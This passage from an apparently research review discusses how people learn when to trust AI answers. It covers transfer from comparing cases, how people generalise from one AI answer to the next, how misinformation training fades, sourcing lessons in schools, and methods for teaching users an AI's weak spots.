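| **The kind of task** | A factual question to a summary of the user's own report | The number of web pages no longer matters, and the user has to compare the summary with the report, so this is far transfer |
| **The model** | The same question to a newer system | It may still hold, or the new model may get such details right |

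By these definitions, the fortress and radiation problems are an example of near transfer, because the same solution works for both even though they look very different.

If comparing cases builds a schema, its advantage over other lessons should be larger for far transfer. Over all subjects, Alfieri and colleagues found the opposite:

| | Near transfer | Far transfer |
|---|---|---|
| **All subjects** | d = 0.52 (288 tests) | d = 0.34 (48 tests) |
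| **Mathematics only** | d = 0.18 (39 tests) | d = 0.41 (32 tests) |

Of the 48 tests of far transfer, 32 were in mathematics. If every test counts equally, the averages outside mathematics are about 0.57 for near transfer and 0.20 for far transfer, a wider gap than in the top row. The 0.20 average comes from only 16 tests.

The overall figures count against the schema account in the form that Alfieri and colleagues tested. They also don't fit the main alternative, that comparing helps learners understand only the cases they compare, because the effect of 0.34 for far transfer is clearly above zero.

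The prediction may have been too strong. A schema should help a person recognise that an old solution fits a problem that looks new, which is what many tests of near transfer measure. Adapting the solution also requires other knowledge, such as why each part of it is there. If so, a lesson about AI mistakes should carry over from questions about museums to questions about motorcycles more easily than from answering factual questions to writing summaries. The figures outside mathematics are consistent with this, but they come from tests in other subjects and cannot confirm it for AI.

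### Judging an AI by one answer

Users also draw their own lessons every time they see an AI succeed or fail. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use an AI's answer to one question to judge whether it will get another right, which the researchers call the *human generalization function*. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

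For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A small language model trained on the judgments was fairly good at ranking pairs by how likely people were to change their minds, scoring 0.81 where guessing scores 0.5. It predicted a change in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. A lesson built on mistakes may therefore shift beliefs more than one built on successes, but it could also make people doubt answers unrelated to the mistakes.

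Vafa and colleagues use calculus to show how a more capable model can serve a user worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first model finds its limits and uses it only for arithmetic, where it is always right. The same user sees the second model do multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, and uses it for all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, a third of its answers are wrong. It still gives twice as many right answers as the first model, so whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

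The researchers then combined these predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. A model scored well if people would expect it to be right where it was right and wrong where it was wrong. When both kinds of mistaken expectation mattered equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. When a wrong answer mattered so much that a user would need to be 99% sure before relying on the model, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best, 0.392.

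That difference between the models is small. The low scores of all eight are more informative, because the score at the 99% level depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt the wrong answers. A score of about 0.38 means that they would give those answers roughly a 60% chance of being right. The models are now old, and the beliefs are predictions for people who had seen a single earlier answer, so we can learn little from these figures about experienced users of current systems.

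People may make such mistakes partly because they expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others, as is often true of people. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also failed to form a full picture of its strengths and weaknesses.

People may also assume that tasks that are hard for them are also hard for an AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Dreyfuss and Raux that found this tendency. Its own experiment was about choices rather than right and wrong answers. Participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose for a human user in a series of decision problems, and on average their predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

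How hard a question is for people can be a poor guide to whether a model will get it wrong. Vafa and colleagues give three examples from Llama-2 70B, one of the eight models they tested. It calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic question. It correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but failed one that asked whether stabbing someone or taking away a child's games was clearly wrong. It solved one puzzle about players swapping positions in a football match but got a very similar one wrong. In each case, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

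A teacher could show this by pairing a hard question that a current model answers correctly with an easy one it gets wrong.

### Lessons that expire

Such a pair of questions may soon stop being useful, because the next model may answer both correctly. A sceptic could say that any lesson about where AI fails will be out of date by the time people learn it. This is a serious objection to teaching lists of weak spots, because an outdated lesson can be worse than none.

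The invented AI from earlier, which was right on 95% of one kind of question and 35% of another, illustrates the danger. Two-thirds of the user's questions were of the first kind. Suppose a new version is right on 98% of the first kind and 90% of the second. The user accepts every answer of the first kind and has three options for the second:

| Answers of the second kind | Verdicts right with the old model | Verdicts right with the new model |
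|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | 75% | 95.3% |
| **Reject** | 85% | 68.7% |
| **Check** | 96.7% | 98.7% |

Someone who learnt to reject answers of the second kind gained ten points with the old model but loses nearly 27 with the new one. Someone who learnt to check those answers still does best, assuming that checking always reveals the truth, but now wastes time because nine checks in ten will find nothing wrong.

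This supports the usual reply to the objection, that lessons about checking may outlast lessons about a particular model's weak spots. A learner can check whether a web page gives the museum's opening date, whichever model wrote the answer. But this reply is an inference, and a new model may fail on questions that the learner has never thought to check. Checking may also get harder, as it did when Google's AI Overviews became more accurate but their links supported the correct answers less often.

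General lessons are also harder to apply. "Check the torque figure for a motorcycle" is easy to follow but may soon be unnecessary. "Check anything where a mistake would be serious" will still apply, but the learner has to recognise each new case it covers and work out how to check it, which is where the students with the fortress story struggled. A teacher could combine specific and general lessons by presenting current weak spots as dated examples and having learners practise finding new ones, for instance by asking each new model a few dozen questions whose answers they already know.

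## How long the learning lasts

A lesson that holds for each new model is of little use if learners stop applying it after a few weeks, and a teacher can't learn whether they will from a test at the end of the lesson. Suppose a learner finishes the exercise on the Marley museum and then immediately marks new answers "use it" or "check it first". The rule about rare details is fresh in their mind, and the two options remind them that some answers need checking. When they ask a chatbot for a footballer's birthday a month later, nothing on the screen reminds them of the lesson.

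Alfieri and colleagues classed a test of comparing cases as immediate if learners could still have had the lesson in working memory, meaning the few things a person can hold in mind at once. That covers 255 of their 336 tests:

| When the test came | Average d in favour of comparing | 95% interval | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Immediately** | 0.57 | 0.50 to 0.64 | 255 |
| **Later the same day** | 0.44 | 0.25 to 0.64 | 22 |
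| **Another day** | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.34 | 59 |

On an immediate test, the average learner who compared cases would outscore about 72% of those who did not. On a test on a later day, they would outscore about 59%. Only the difference between the top and bottom rows is statistically reliable.

Each row here averages different experiments, so the figures aren't a forgetting curve, which would follow the same learners over time. The experiments also differed in what the other group did and in what learners looked for. Alfieri and colleagues found that the difference between delays held when they split the tests by either of these, so delay probably does matter, but the table can't show how much. The effect size d measures one group's lead over another, not how much anyone remembers, and that lead may not shrink at all if both groups forget at the same pace.

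The lead didn't shrink when a teacher stated the principle after the comparison. In those 29 tests it was 1.07 when learners were tested immediately and 1.60 when they were tested on another day, a difference that could be due to chance. Alfieri and colleagues suggest that learners treat a pattern they found themselves as tentative, and lose it unless something confirms it. That would be another reason to state the principle afterwards, though the evidence comes from the same few papers.

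### The same stories a week later

Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, varied the delay while keeping the lesson much the same. Students read and summarised stories such as the fortress and the fire, then tried the radiation problem, first unprompted and then with a hint to use the stories. As a baseline, about 10% of people solve the problem without any story.

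In the first experiment, students got the problem straight after the stories. Of those who had described how two such stories were alike, 47% solved it without a hint, compared with 16% of those who had only summarised them. After the hint, the rates were similar, at 68% and 74%. Comparing seems to have helped students think of the solution more than it helped them understand it.

The second experiment, with 97 students, put a delay between the stories and the radiation problem. The experimenters said they were collecting data for several separate studies, and after the stories everyone spent half an hour on a social psychology questionnaire. Some students then got the problem, while others got it a week later in a different room. Among those who had compared the stories, 11% solved the problem unprompted after half an hour and 7% after a week. Students who hadn't compared them did about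 as well (10% and 6%), so comparing no longer gave an advantage.

Nearly all of the drop happened within half an hour, and Catrambone and Holyoak attribute it more to the change of setting than to the passing of time. In Spencer and Weisberg's experiments, a new presenter was enough to make most students miss the link, even when the problem came immediately. But Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, found plenty of unprompted transfer after several days. Catrambone and Holyoak say such transfer occurs when the story and the problem share an obvious surface feature. They also note, though, that time can hardly pass without the setting changing too.

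The other three experiments tried to bring the transfer back. The third, with 65 students, reworded the radiation problem to mention rays reaching the tumour "all at once", which echoes the stories. Unprompted solutions rose only to 20% after half an hour and 23% after a week. The gain came mostly from students who had included part of the solution when they described how the stories were alike. Six of those 15 solved the problem unprompted, compared with one of the other 18.

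Many students had filled their descriptions with irrelevant similarities, such as a hero who saves the day. The fourth experiment, with 90 students, therefore used more pointed questions. One group answered questions about how the goals, obstacles and methods were alike. The other group worked through the comparison in small steps. For example, they read a sentence about why the fortress was hard to capture and a matching one about the fire, then wrote a third in more general words. This second group also solved a third case, about lighting a model ship in an aquarium without disturbing the fish.

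All the students who read the stories then saw model answers containing the whole principle and tried to reproduce them from memory. Even so, only 10% of those given the first set of questions solved the radiation problem unprompted. Of those given the second set and the third case, 18% solved the original version and 53% solved the reworded one.

The fifth experiment combined the step-by-step questions, the third case and the reworded problem, and tested students a week later. Of 23 students, 17 (74%) solved the problem unprompted. Solving the third case themselves or reading it as a story made no clear difference. With so few students, the true rate could be from about 54% to 87%, and the experiment had no comparison group without the additions. But even 54% is far above the rates of 7% and 23% among earlier students who waited a week.

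The hint makes it possible to sort the students who compared stories into three groups:

| Experiment and delay | Solved it unprompted | Solved it only after the hint | Never solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First, no delay** | 47% | 21% | 32% |
| **Second, half an hour** | 11% | 60% | 29% |
| **Second, a week** | 7% | 40% | 53% |
| **Third, half an hour** | 20% | 45% | 35% |
| **Third, a week** | 23% | 38% | 38% |
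| **Fifth, a week** | 74% | 17% | 9% |

Students in the middle column still knew enough to solve the problem. After half an hour, more students were in the middle column and fewer in the first than with no delay, while the share who never solved the problem hardly changed. After a week, some students seem to have lost the solution altogether in the second experiment, but not in the third. The groups that waited a week in those two experiments had only 15 and 13 students, so the difference may be due to chance.

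A teacher could adapt the step-by-step questions to lessons about AI answers. Learners might read "The AI got the library's opening date wrong because few pages state it" and "The AI got the axle nut's setting wrong because few pages state it", then write a third sentence that covers both. Nobody has tested this. The reworded problem is harder to adapt, because an AI's answer won't usually be worded like the lesson.

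### How fast training against misinformation fades

Researchers have measured fading on a much larger scale in training against misinformation. One common kind is *inoculation*, which warns people that someone may try to mislead them and shows them a weakened example of how. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, report five experiments with 11,759 people. Some read a text about a misleading petition on climate science, some played a game in which they spread fake news, and some watched a short video about emotionally manipulative language. Some also had a booster session after eight or nine days. The figures are effect sizes (d) against people who had no training:

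| Training | Straight after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text** | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| **Game** | 0.78 | 0.24 (may be zero) | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| **Video** | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text and the game lost half or more of their effect in just over a week. The three kinds of training were measured by different outcomes, so comparing the rows reveals little about which is best. Nearly half the people due back after a month in the text and game experiments dropped out, leaving too few in the game experiment to tell whether a weak effect remained.

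For the video, a booster that recapped how to spot manipulative language raised the effect to 0.44. A second warning about the threat (0.26) or a repeat of the whole video (0.25) left it about where it was with no booster. This resembles the difference between telling people that AI makes mistakes and telling them how to find the mistakes.

Maertens and colleagues conclude that how much people remember of the training best predicts how long its effect lasts. Their results for boosters complicate this conclusion. Rewatching the video improved people's recall of it by 0.33 standard deviations and a recap improved it by 0.27, but only the recap clearly improved their judgments. Perhaps the recap helped people remember the part of the lesson they needed for the judgments, while rewatching helped them remember other things about the video.

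Testing people soon after training can act as a booster. In *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024), people judged social media posts 48 hours after a training video. Those who had also judged posts right after the video were still better than untrained people at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.42), but those who hadn't were no better (d = 0.01). A second experiment, with a game, gave very similar results and suggested that the early test works by strengthening people's memory of the lesson.

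*Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* had reported similar results. In one experiment, which tested players regularly, the effect of a training game lasted at least three months. In another, without the regular tests, the effect was no longer significant after two months.

A test at the end of a lesson is a poor measure of how much people will retain a month later, but taking the test may help them retain it. An experiment that tests everyone on the first day can therefore exaggerate how long its training lasts, because ordinary learners may never take a test.

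Other studies have found similar losses. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* cites an effect that fell from 0.95 to 0.28 within a week, and two smaller effects that fell from 0.20 to 0.08 in the United States and from 0.13 to 0.05 in India. *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation*, a 2025 review, concludes that such training needs repetition and regular testing, perhaps indefinitely.

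### A month of help from a chatbot

Regular use of a helpful AI may not be the kind of practice that keeps a skill alive. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They discussed each item with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right verdict, and judged it again. Then they judged four new items alone.

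With the chatbot's help, people's accuracy rose by an average of 21 points. When they judged new items alone afterwards, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. Their judgments before talking to the chatbot were 6.8 points less accurate in the last session, but the 95% interval ran from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise, so there may have been no change. Neither measure shows that people learned to spot fakes on their own.

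The decline after using the chatbot came almost entirely from fake items, on which accuracy fell by about 26 points over the month. People accepted more fake items but about as many real ones as before, so they had become both less cautious and worse at telling the two apart.

Forgetting is unlikely to explain the fall, because people judged the new items minutes after the conversation. Rani and colleagues suggest that people had come to depend on the chatbot or were tired. The study had no group that did the same task without a chatbot, so boredom with a repetitive study could also account for some of the fall. The researchers had removed the six items that the chatbot misjudged, so relying on it was sensible, and the results can't show whether people would have learnt to notice its mistakes.

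Many participants felt they were learning. Rani and colleagues describe 18 of the 67 as starting out sceptical and growing more confident in the AI, and one of them said in the last session that the AI had taught them to check claims against several credible sources. But the chatbot had been doing much of the checking for them. In Capewell and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people whose learning lasted had judged posts for themselves.

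Some conversations may have been better practice than others. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation but better alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). But Rani and colleagues looked for 21 such strategies, and with that many correlations a few will look meaningful by chance.

### Which reminder would help

A learner who accepts a wrong date from an AI a month after a lesson may have forgotten the principle, or may still know it but not have thought of it. A learner who has forgotten the principle needs to hear it again, as in the recap video, because being told to remember last month's lesson won't help. One who still knows it needs only a brief reminder, but it has to come while they are reading the AI's answer. A recap in class might do little for them, because they would stop thinking about the principle again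 after leaving.

Studies of training against misinformation give more evidence about forgetting a lesson than about failing to use it. Maertens and colleagues asked people how reliable or manipulative each post was, which prompted them to use the training. If the effect fades even then, people have probably forgotten part of the lesson. Outside an experiment, nobody asks them that question, so they may use less of what they remember.

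A teacher could find out which problem learners have by copying Catrambone and Holyoak's procedure. A week or more after the lesson, someone other than the teacher asks the learners to write a short guide to a town with a chatbot's help. Some of the chatbot's answers are wrong, and the experimenter records which ones learners check. They then do the same for a second town, after a hint to use what they learnt the week before. Suppose discrimination (d′) was 0.84 before the lesson and 1.42 at the end of it:

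| d′ a week later, unprompted | d′ after the hint | Likely explanation | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42 | 1.42 | Learners remember the lesson and use it | Nothing more for now |
| 0.84 | 1.42 | They know it but don't think of it | A nudge while they use the AI |
| 0.84 | 0.84 | They have lost it | Teaching it again, with more practice |

A second group without the lesson should get a similar hint to be careful, in case the hint alone improves people's judgment. The teacher should also measure response bias (c), because a hint may only make learners check everything. Few studies of related training have tested people even a month later, although a Norwegian course on judging sources included a follow-up after five and a half weeks.

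## The closest tested use, judging whether a source is reliable

The Norwegian course belongs to research on *sourcing*, which means using facts about a document, such as its author, publisher and date, to decide how much to believe it. This research comes closest to testing whether comparing cases could teach people when to trust an AI. The students read texts of uneven quality on subjects they know little about, and many look only at the content. In three of the experiments, students compared the reasoning of a reader who considered the sources with that of one who judged by other things, such as how interesting a text was.

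### Two readers of the same texts

Braasch and colleagues tried the method first, in 2013, in a 60-minute lesson with 130 students in their last year of upper-secondary school. The students read two accounts, supposedly by other students, of how they had judged some texts on a scientific controversy. One student trusted a text because its title contained the right key words. The other asked whether the authors knew the subject, and considered the type of text, where it had appeared and when. The class then decided whose approach was better and why, with students working alone, in pairs and all together.

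Afterwards, the students ranked texts on a different issue by how useful they were, and gave their reasons. Brante and Strømsø, in *Sourcing in text comprehension*, a 2018 review of 18 teaching experiments, calculate the lesson's effects in *g*, a version of d that corrects for small samples:

| What the students did | g, compared with ordinary lessons |
|---|---|
| **Ranked the texts as an expert would** | 0.37 |
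| **Gave the type of text as a reason** | 1.24 |
| **Gave the author as a reason** | 1.22 |
| **Gave the date as a reason** | 0.89 |
| **Gave the author's credentials as a reason** | 0.77 |
| **Gave the place of publication as a reason** | 0.63 |

The average student who had the lesson ranked the texts better than about 64% of the students who didn't, and mentioned the author more than about 89% of them did. The lesson changed students' stated reasons much more than their rankings.

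In *Promoting Web-Source Evaluation and Comprehension of Conflicting Online Documents*, Mason, Moè and colleagues (2022) taught a similar lesson to younger students and compared it with teaching the rules directly. The students were 161 Italian eighth-graders, aged about 13, in nine classes. Every class spent two lessons reading the same two pairs of texts. One pair was about genetically modified food, with one text by a professor of agricultural microbiology and the other from a gourmet food site. The other pair was about the extinction of the dinosaurs, with one text from the bulletin of a national astrophysics institute and the other from a dinosaur site, written by the person who ran it.

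Three of the classes also read what two invented pupils thought of each pair. The careful pupil noticed that one of the food texts was by a university professor and the other by gourmets, and concluded that only the professor was an expert. The careless pupil preferred the dinosaur site because it was easier and more interesting, and liked the idea of a big asteroid but not of volcanoes. The classes knew that one pupil's approach was better, but had to work out which and explain why.

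Another three classes read three pages of advice on judging websites and applied it to the texts with a worksheet. The advice was to ask who the author is, how reliable the information is and how well the site explains it. The last three classes just read the texts.

Everyone then read four web pages about whether mobile phones harm health. The pages were a newspaper interview with a molecular biologist, a report by a paediatrician for a national association, an article by the webmaster of a phone magazine, and the blog of an unknown supporter of natural living. Students ranked the pages by reliability, gave their reasons and wrote a short essay.

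| | Compared two readers (58 students) | Learnt stated rules (51) | No lesson on sources (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ranking score, out of 2** | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.29 |
| **Cited the source of the most reliable page** | 64% | 76% | 16% |
| **Cited the content of the most reliable page** | 60% | 53% | 88% |
| **Cited the source of the least reliable page** | 49% | 55% | 14% |
| **Score for argument in the essay, out of 3** | 1.28 | 1.31 | 0.96 |

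The percentages seem to cover only the students who placed that page correctly, because the counts for the second row imply groups of 42, 38 and 32. Of all the students in each group, about 47%, 57% and 10% placed the interview correctly and cited its source. The gap between the students who had a lesson and those who didn't is still large.

Mason and colleagues expected comparing readers to work better than stating rules, but it did not. The students who learnt the rules also practised them on pairs of texts that differed in reliability, so the study did not purely compare cases with rules. Still, it gives teachers no reason to think that comparing two readers works better than giving students clear advice and having them use it.

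### Better reasons without better judgments

The ranking scores were almost the same in all three groups, although the reasons students gave differed greatly. One explanation is that students learnt the right reasons without judging any better. Before the lesson, a student might rank the scientist's interview first because it is well written. Afterwards, the student might still rank it first but cite the scientist's expertise. That student would be no better prepared to judge a well-written page by someone who knows nothing about the subject.

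Mason and colleagues suggest instead that the ranking task was too easy, since students had only four pages to rank and may have seen the differences without a lesson. In an earlier experiment by Mason and two other colleagues, ninth-graders ranked nine documents, and those who had learnt rules for judging websites did better (g = 0.62).

The scores don't fit this explanation very well. If the task had been easy, the students without a lesson should have scored close to 2, but they averaged 1.29. The score seems to count how many of the two more reliable pages a student ranked in the top two, in which case guessing would average 1 and these students did only a little better than guessing.

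A third possibility is that the test was too crude to detect a modest improvement. The students who compared readers scored 0.09 points higher than those with no lesson, or about 0.14 standard deviations. With groups of this size, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.23 to 0.52, a range that includes the 0.37 from Braasch and colleagues' lesson. This range is probably too narrow, because it ignores that whole classes learnt together.

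A larger body of evidence suggests that such lessons improve judgment, but less than they improve knowledge. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 experiments with 17,120 participants, though most of the experiments didn't use contrasting cases. The average effect was 0.42. The effect was 0.52 on what people knew about sources, 0.51 on how they searched, and 0.29 on their judgments of credibility.

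Better reasons don't always come with better judgments, even within one experiment. Brante and Strømsø include a 2011 study by Zhang and Duke, who taught 242 fourth- and fifth-graders to ask who had written a website, why and when. The children gave much better reasons for trusting or distrusting websites (g = 1.01) and ranked a set of them better (0.97), but their ratings of how trustworthy each site was didn't improve (−0.03).

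Learners' explanations, like their answers to a true-or-false quiz, therefore can't tell a teacher whether a lesson on AI has worked.

### A six-week course

Bråten, Brante and Strømsø (2019), in *Teaching Sourcing in Upper-Secondary School*, gave the method much more time. In six classes at a Norwegian school, 117 students aged about 16 had nine 90-minute lessons over six weeks. Another 133 students, in six other classes, had their usual language lessons.

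The first three lessons each used contrasting cases. In the lesson on choosing texts, one invented student considered who had written each text, while the other went by interest and personal opinion. In the lesson on reading, the careful student used facts about the author to predict and interpret what the text said. In the lesson on writing, the class compared an essay that linked each view to its source with one that named no sources. The class spent the other six lessons on an essay and a group presentation, which teachers graded partly on how students used sources.

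A week after the course, each student saw a list of ten texts about either climate change or nuclear power. The authors ranged from school pupils with blogs to science professors. Students chose the texts they wanted to use for a letter to a newspaper, explained each choice and wrote the letter. Five and a half weeks after the course, they did the same for the other topic.

| Reasons based on the source, per chosen text | Course | Usual lessons | d |
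|---|---|---|---|
| **A week after the course** | 1.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| **Five and a half weeks after** | 1.19 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The course students' lead fell by about half, from 1.13 reasons per text to 0.55. The effect size fell less because scores varied less the second time. At the later test, the course students also remembered more about the sources of the texts they had used (d = 0.72) and referred to sources nearly three times as often in their letters.

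These students' retention was better than in most of the training against misinformation, but taking the first test may have helped them remember, as early testing did in Capewell and colleagues' experiments.

The course differed from the usual lessons in much more than its use of contrasting cases. Its students had 13.5 hours of teaching that emphasised sources, practised on real assignments and knew that sources affected their grades. When Bråten and colleagues observed two lessons in the other classes, nobody mentioned sources. The researchers say they cannot attribute the effects to any one part of the course. A fairer test of comparing cases would give both groups the same hours, assignments and grading, but have one group study the careful and careless students separately instead of side by side.

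The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. This doesn't change the conclusions from the two results in the table, which are too large to plausibly be due to chance. It does matter for a weaker result, in which students who took the course moved between ideas from different texts more often in their first letters. The p-value of 0.025 would have been 0.05 in an ordinary two-tailed test, and the difference had disappeared by the second letter.

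For anyone interested in AI, the most important limit is that the researchers didn't measure whether students chose more reliable texts. They counted reasons and references, and measured reading time and memory for sources, all of which show how much attention students paid to sources. Some reasons were thin, such as "The author is a professor", and others were thoughtful. One student chose an article by an engineer at the oil company Statoil to get a different perspective, and expected her to promote the company's view. Paying attention to sources is probably necessary for judging them well, but a student can notice that an author is a professor without asking whether the professor knows anything about nuclear power.

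One experiment measured something closer to accuracy. In 2016, Stadtler and colleagues taught 56 vocational students for 90 minutes about how people become experts. The students practised working out which author had the relevant expertise in pairs of texts that disagreed. Afterwards, they agreed with the relevant expert more often than students who had not had the lesson, by 0.93 standard deviations in Brante and Strømsø's calculation. The experiment was small, but comparing two sources that disagree seems at least as promising as comparing two readers.

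### What an AI's answer leaves out

A learner who tries the careful student's method on an AI's answer has much less to work with:

| What a careful reader checks | On a web page | In an AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Author** | Often a name, sometimes with qualifications | The same system writes every answer |
| **Publisher** | A newspaper, a journal, an association or a private blog | The same company every time |
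| **Date** | Often near the top of the page | The day of the question, however old the information is |
| **Type of text** | A textbook, a news report, an advertisement | Much the same style whatever the information came from |
| **Agreement with others** | Pages by other authors | A second answer, which may repeat the same mistake |

Knowing the author and publisher can help someone choose between an AI and an encyclopaedia, but not between two answers from the same AI. Both answers have the same author and publisher, so these have no cue validity.

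A serious obstacle to applying these lessons to chatbots is that the students learnt to look for facts printed on the page, whereas a chatbot user has to find them elsewhere. Even between more similar kinds of source, the skill may carry over only in part. *Students evaluating the trustworthiness of historical sources and internet sources* (2024) reports that 112 ninth-graders did about equally well on both on average, but that their scores on the two were only moderately correlated.

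If an AI gives links, learners can judge the linked pages as the students judged theirs, but they also have to check that each page supports the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusted site is right 98% of the time and the AI reports the site's content correctly 85% of the time. A user who accepts the answer after seeing the site's name will be right about 83% of the time (0.98 × 0.85), while one who opens the page and uses its content will be right 98% of the time.

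People can miss this second step even when they are asked to assess the links. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators rated chatbots' answers, including one about using AI in the classroom. Most of that answer's references offered only general guidelines and had little to do with teaching, but the evaluators still rated them favourably. Brante and Strømsø similarly note that ordinary sources can be credible without being relevant, and that many lessons on sourcing don't emphasise this.

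Users may also have to ask for sources before they can check them. In one part of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, where people used ChatGPT itself, it gave sources in only 17 of 48 cases in the first set of tasks. Over the whole study, participants submitted the right answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT was wrong. In seven of these, they had checked sources. In the other four, ChatGPT had given none, and participants found the right answer in other ways, such as by asking repeatedly. These numbers are small and come from an older version of ChatGPT, and people who check sources may simply be more careful.

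The chatbot's design could take over some of the effort. Participants in *When Should I Trust This* (2026) liked answers that quoted the source directly, because they could see which part of the answer came from it. Several had come across links that didn't open or that the AI had made up.

*Lateral reading* may be the most suitable kind of existing lesson. Researchers developed it by watching professional fact-checkers, who spend little time on a page and quickly look up what other sites say about its author or publisher. Fendt and colleagues found an average effect of 0.55 for lessons in lateral reading, compared with 0.35 to 0.42 for the other three approaches, although the estimates are too uncertain to be sure of the order. Looking elsewhere suits an AI's answer because the answer itself has so few useful features. But a chatbot user can't look up the author, and has to look up the claim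 instead.

### Extending the lessons to chatbots

Some students already apply part of the method to chatbots. In *What does it mean to use AI critically* (2026), one student was open to all of a chatbot's suggestions but planned to check the facts afterwards. Another was satisfied because "It explained the concept well", which is similar to the careless pupil's reason for preferring the dinosaur site.

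In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop on language models with French pupils aged 13 to 15. Pupils learnt how the models work and fail, discussed common problems in the models' answers, and practised improving questions to a chatbot. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not taken the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question, and half of the suggested questions left out information the chatbot needed.

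After using a poor question, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their judgments of whether the chatbot's answer was correct also depended more on the quality of the question, which suggests they were better at noticing poor answers. They scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 out of 20, against 10.3).

The workshop didn't teach sourcing, and Clerc and colleagues deliberately left out checking facts against other sources. The answers in their test were mostly poor because the question was incomplete, which is a different problem from a wrong date stated confidently in reply to a clear question. The pupils also didn't compare careful and careless users, and no published experiment seems to have tested that comparison with AI answers.

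A teacher could adapt the method by inventing two users who both ask when Bob Marley's home became a museum and get the answer 1987:

| User | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| **Careless** | It gives an exact year and three links, so it has obviously looked this up. One of the links is Wikipedia, which is usually right. I'll use 1987. |
| **Careful** | I opened the links. The Facebook page doesn't give an opening date, the travel blog isn't exact, and Wikipedia gives both 1986 and 1987. I'll look for the museum's own website before I use either. |

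Both users pay attention to sources, and the careless one even gives a reason that would have counted in the Norwegian study, but only the careful user reads the sources. Mason and colleagues' careless pupil noticed where the texts came from but judged them by how easy and interesting they were. If the careless user here accepted 1987 only because the answer read well, learners might conclude that noticing the links is enough.

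To test the lesson, an experimenter could have one group compare these two users, teach a second group the rule "open the link and find the exact claim", and give a third group neither. All three would then accept or reject a new set of right and wrong answers, with links they could open, so the experimenter could calculate d′ and c. The groups would have to be much larger than Mason and colleagues'. If the lesson improved judgment by 0.29 standard deviations, the average in Fendt and colleagues' review, the experiment would need nearly 190 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It would need even more people to detect whether comparing users worked better than stating the rule.

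## Attempts to teach people when to rely on AI

Researchers have also trained people to work with a particular AI system, usually in one short session before they start using it. Most of these experiments involved image classifiers or simulated systems, not chatbots. A change in accuracy or reliance isn't enough to determine whether a lesson changed people's discrimination (d′) or only their response bias (c). Few researchers calculated either measure for the AI's advice, but their figures often allow a rough estimate.

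### Teaching people where an AI is weak

A short lesson has room for only a few examples, so the teacher should choose ones that correct mistakes people would otherwise make. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, wrote a program that makes this choice. It needs a set of questions with known answers, the AI's answers, and an estimate of how often the learner would get each question right alone. It then follows these steps:

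1. It marks the better choice for each question. If the AI is at least as likely as the learner to be right, the better choice is to let the AI answer.
2. It simulates a learner, who starts with a habit, such as handing over any question that looks hard. After studying an example, the simulated learner applies its lesson to every question that is similar enough and keeps to the habit everywhere else.
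3. It tries out every example, with different limits on how similar a question must be for the lesson to apply. It rejects any limit that takes in questions with a different better choice. It then adds the example that would do most to improve the simulated learner's results.
4. It repeats step 3 until it has enough examples.
5. For each example, it finds two more questions, one just inside the limit and one just outside. The better choice is different for these two, so they show the learner where the lesson stops applying.

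Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner faces 100 questions on four topics and has a habit of letting the AI answer those on films and politics:

| Topic | Questions | Right if the learner answers | Right if the AI answers | Learner's habit | Extra right answers after one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Films** | 30 | 20 | 0 | Hand over | 20 |
| **Music** | 30 | 15 | 30 | Answer alone | 15 |
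| **Politics** | 20 | 15 | 20 | Hand over | 0 |
| **Football** | 20 | 10 | 0 | Answer alone | 0 |

The learner starts with 45 right answers. The program first picks a question about films, which raises the score to 65, and then one about music, which raises it to 80, the highest possible. It skips politics and football because the learner's habits there are already right.

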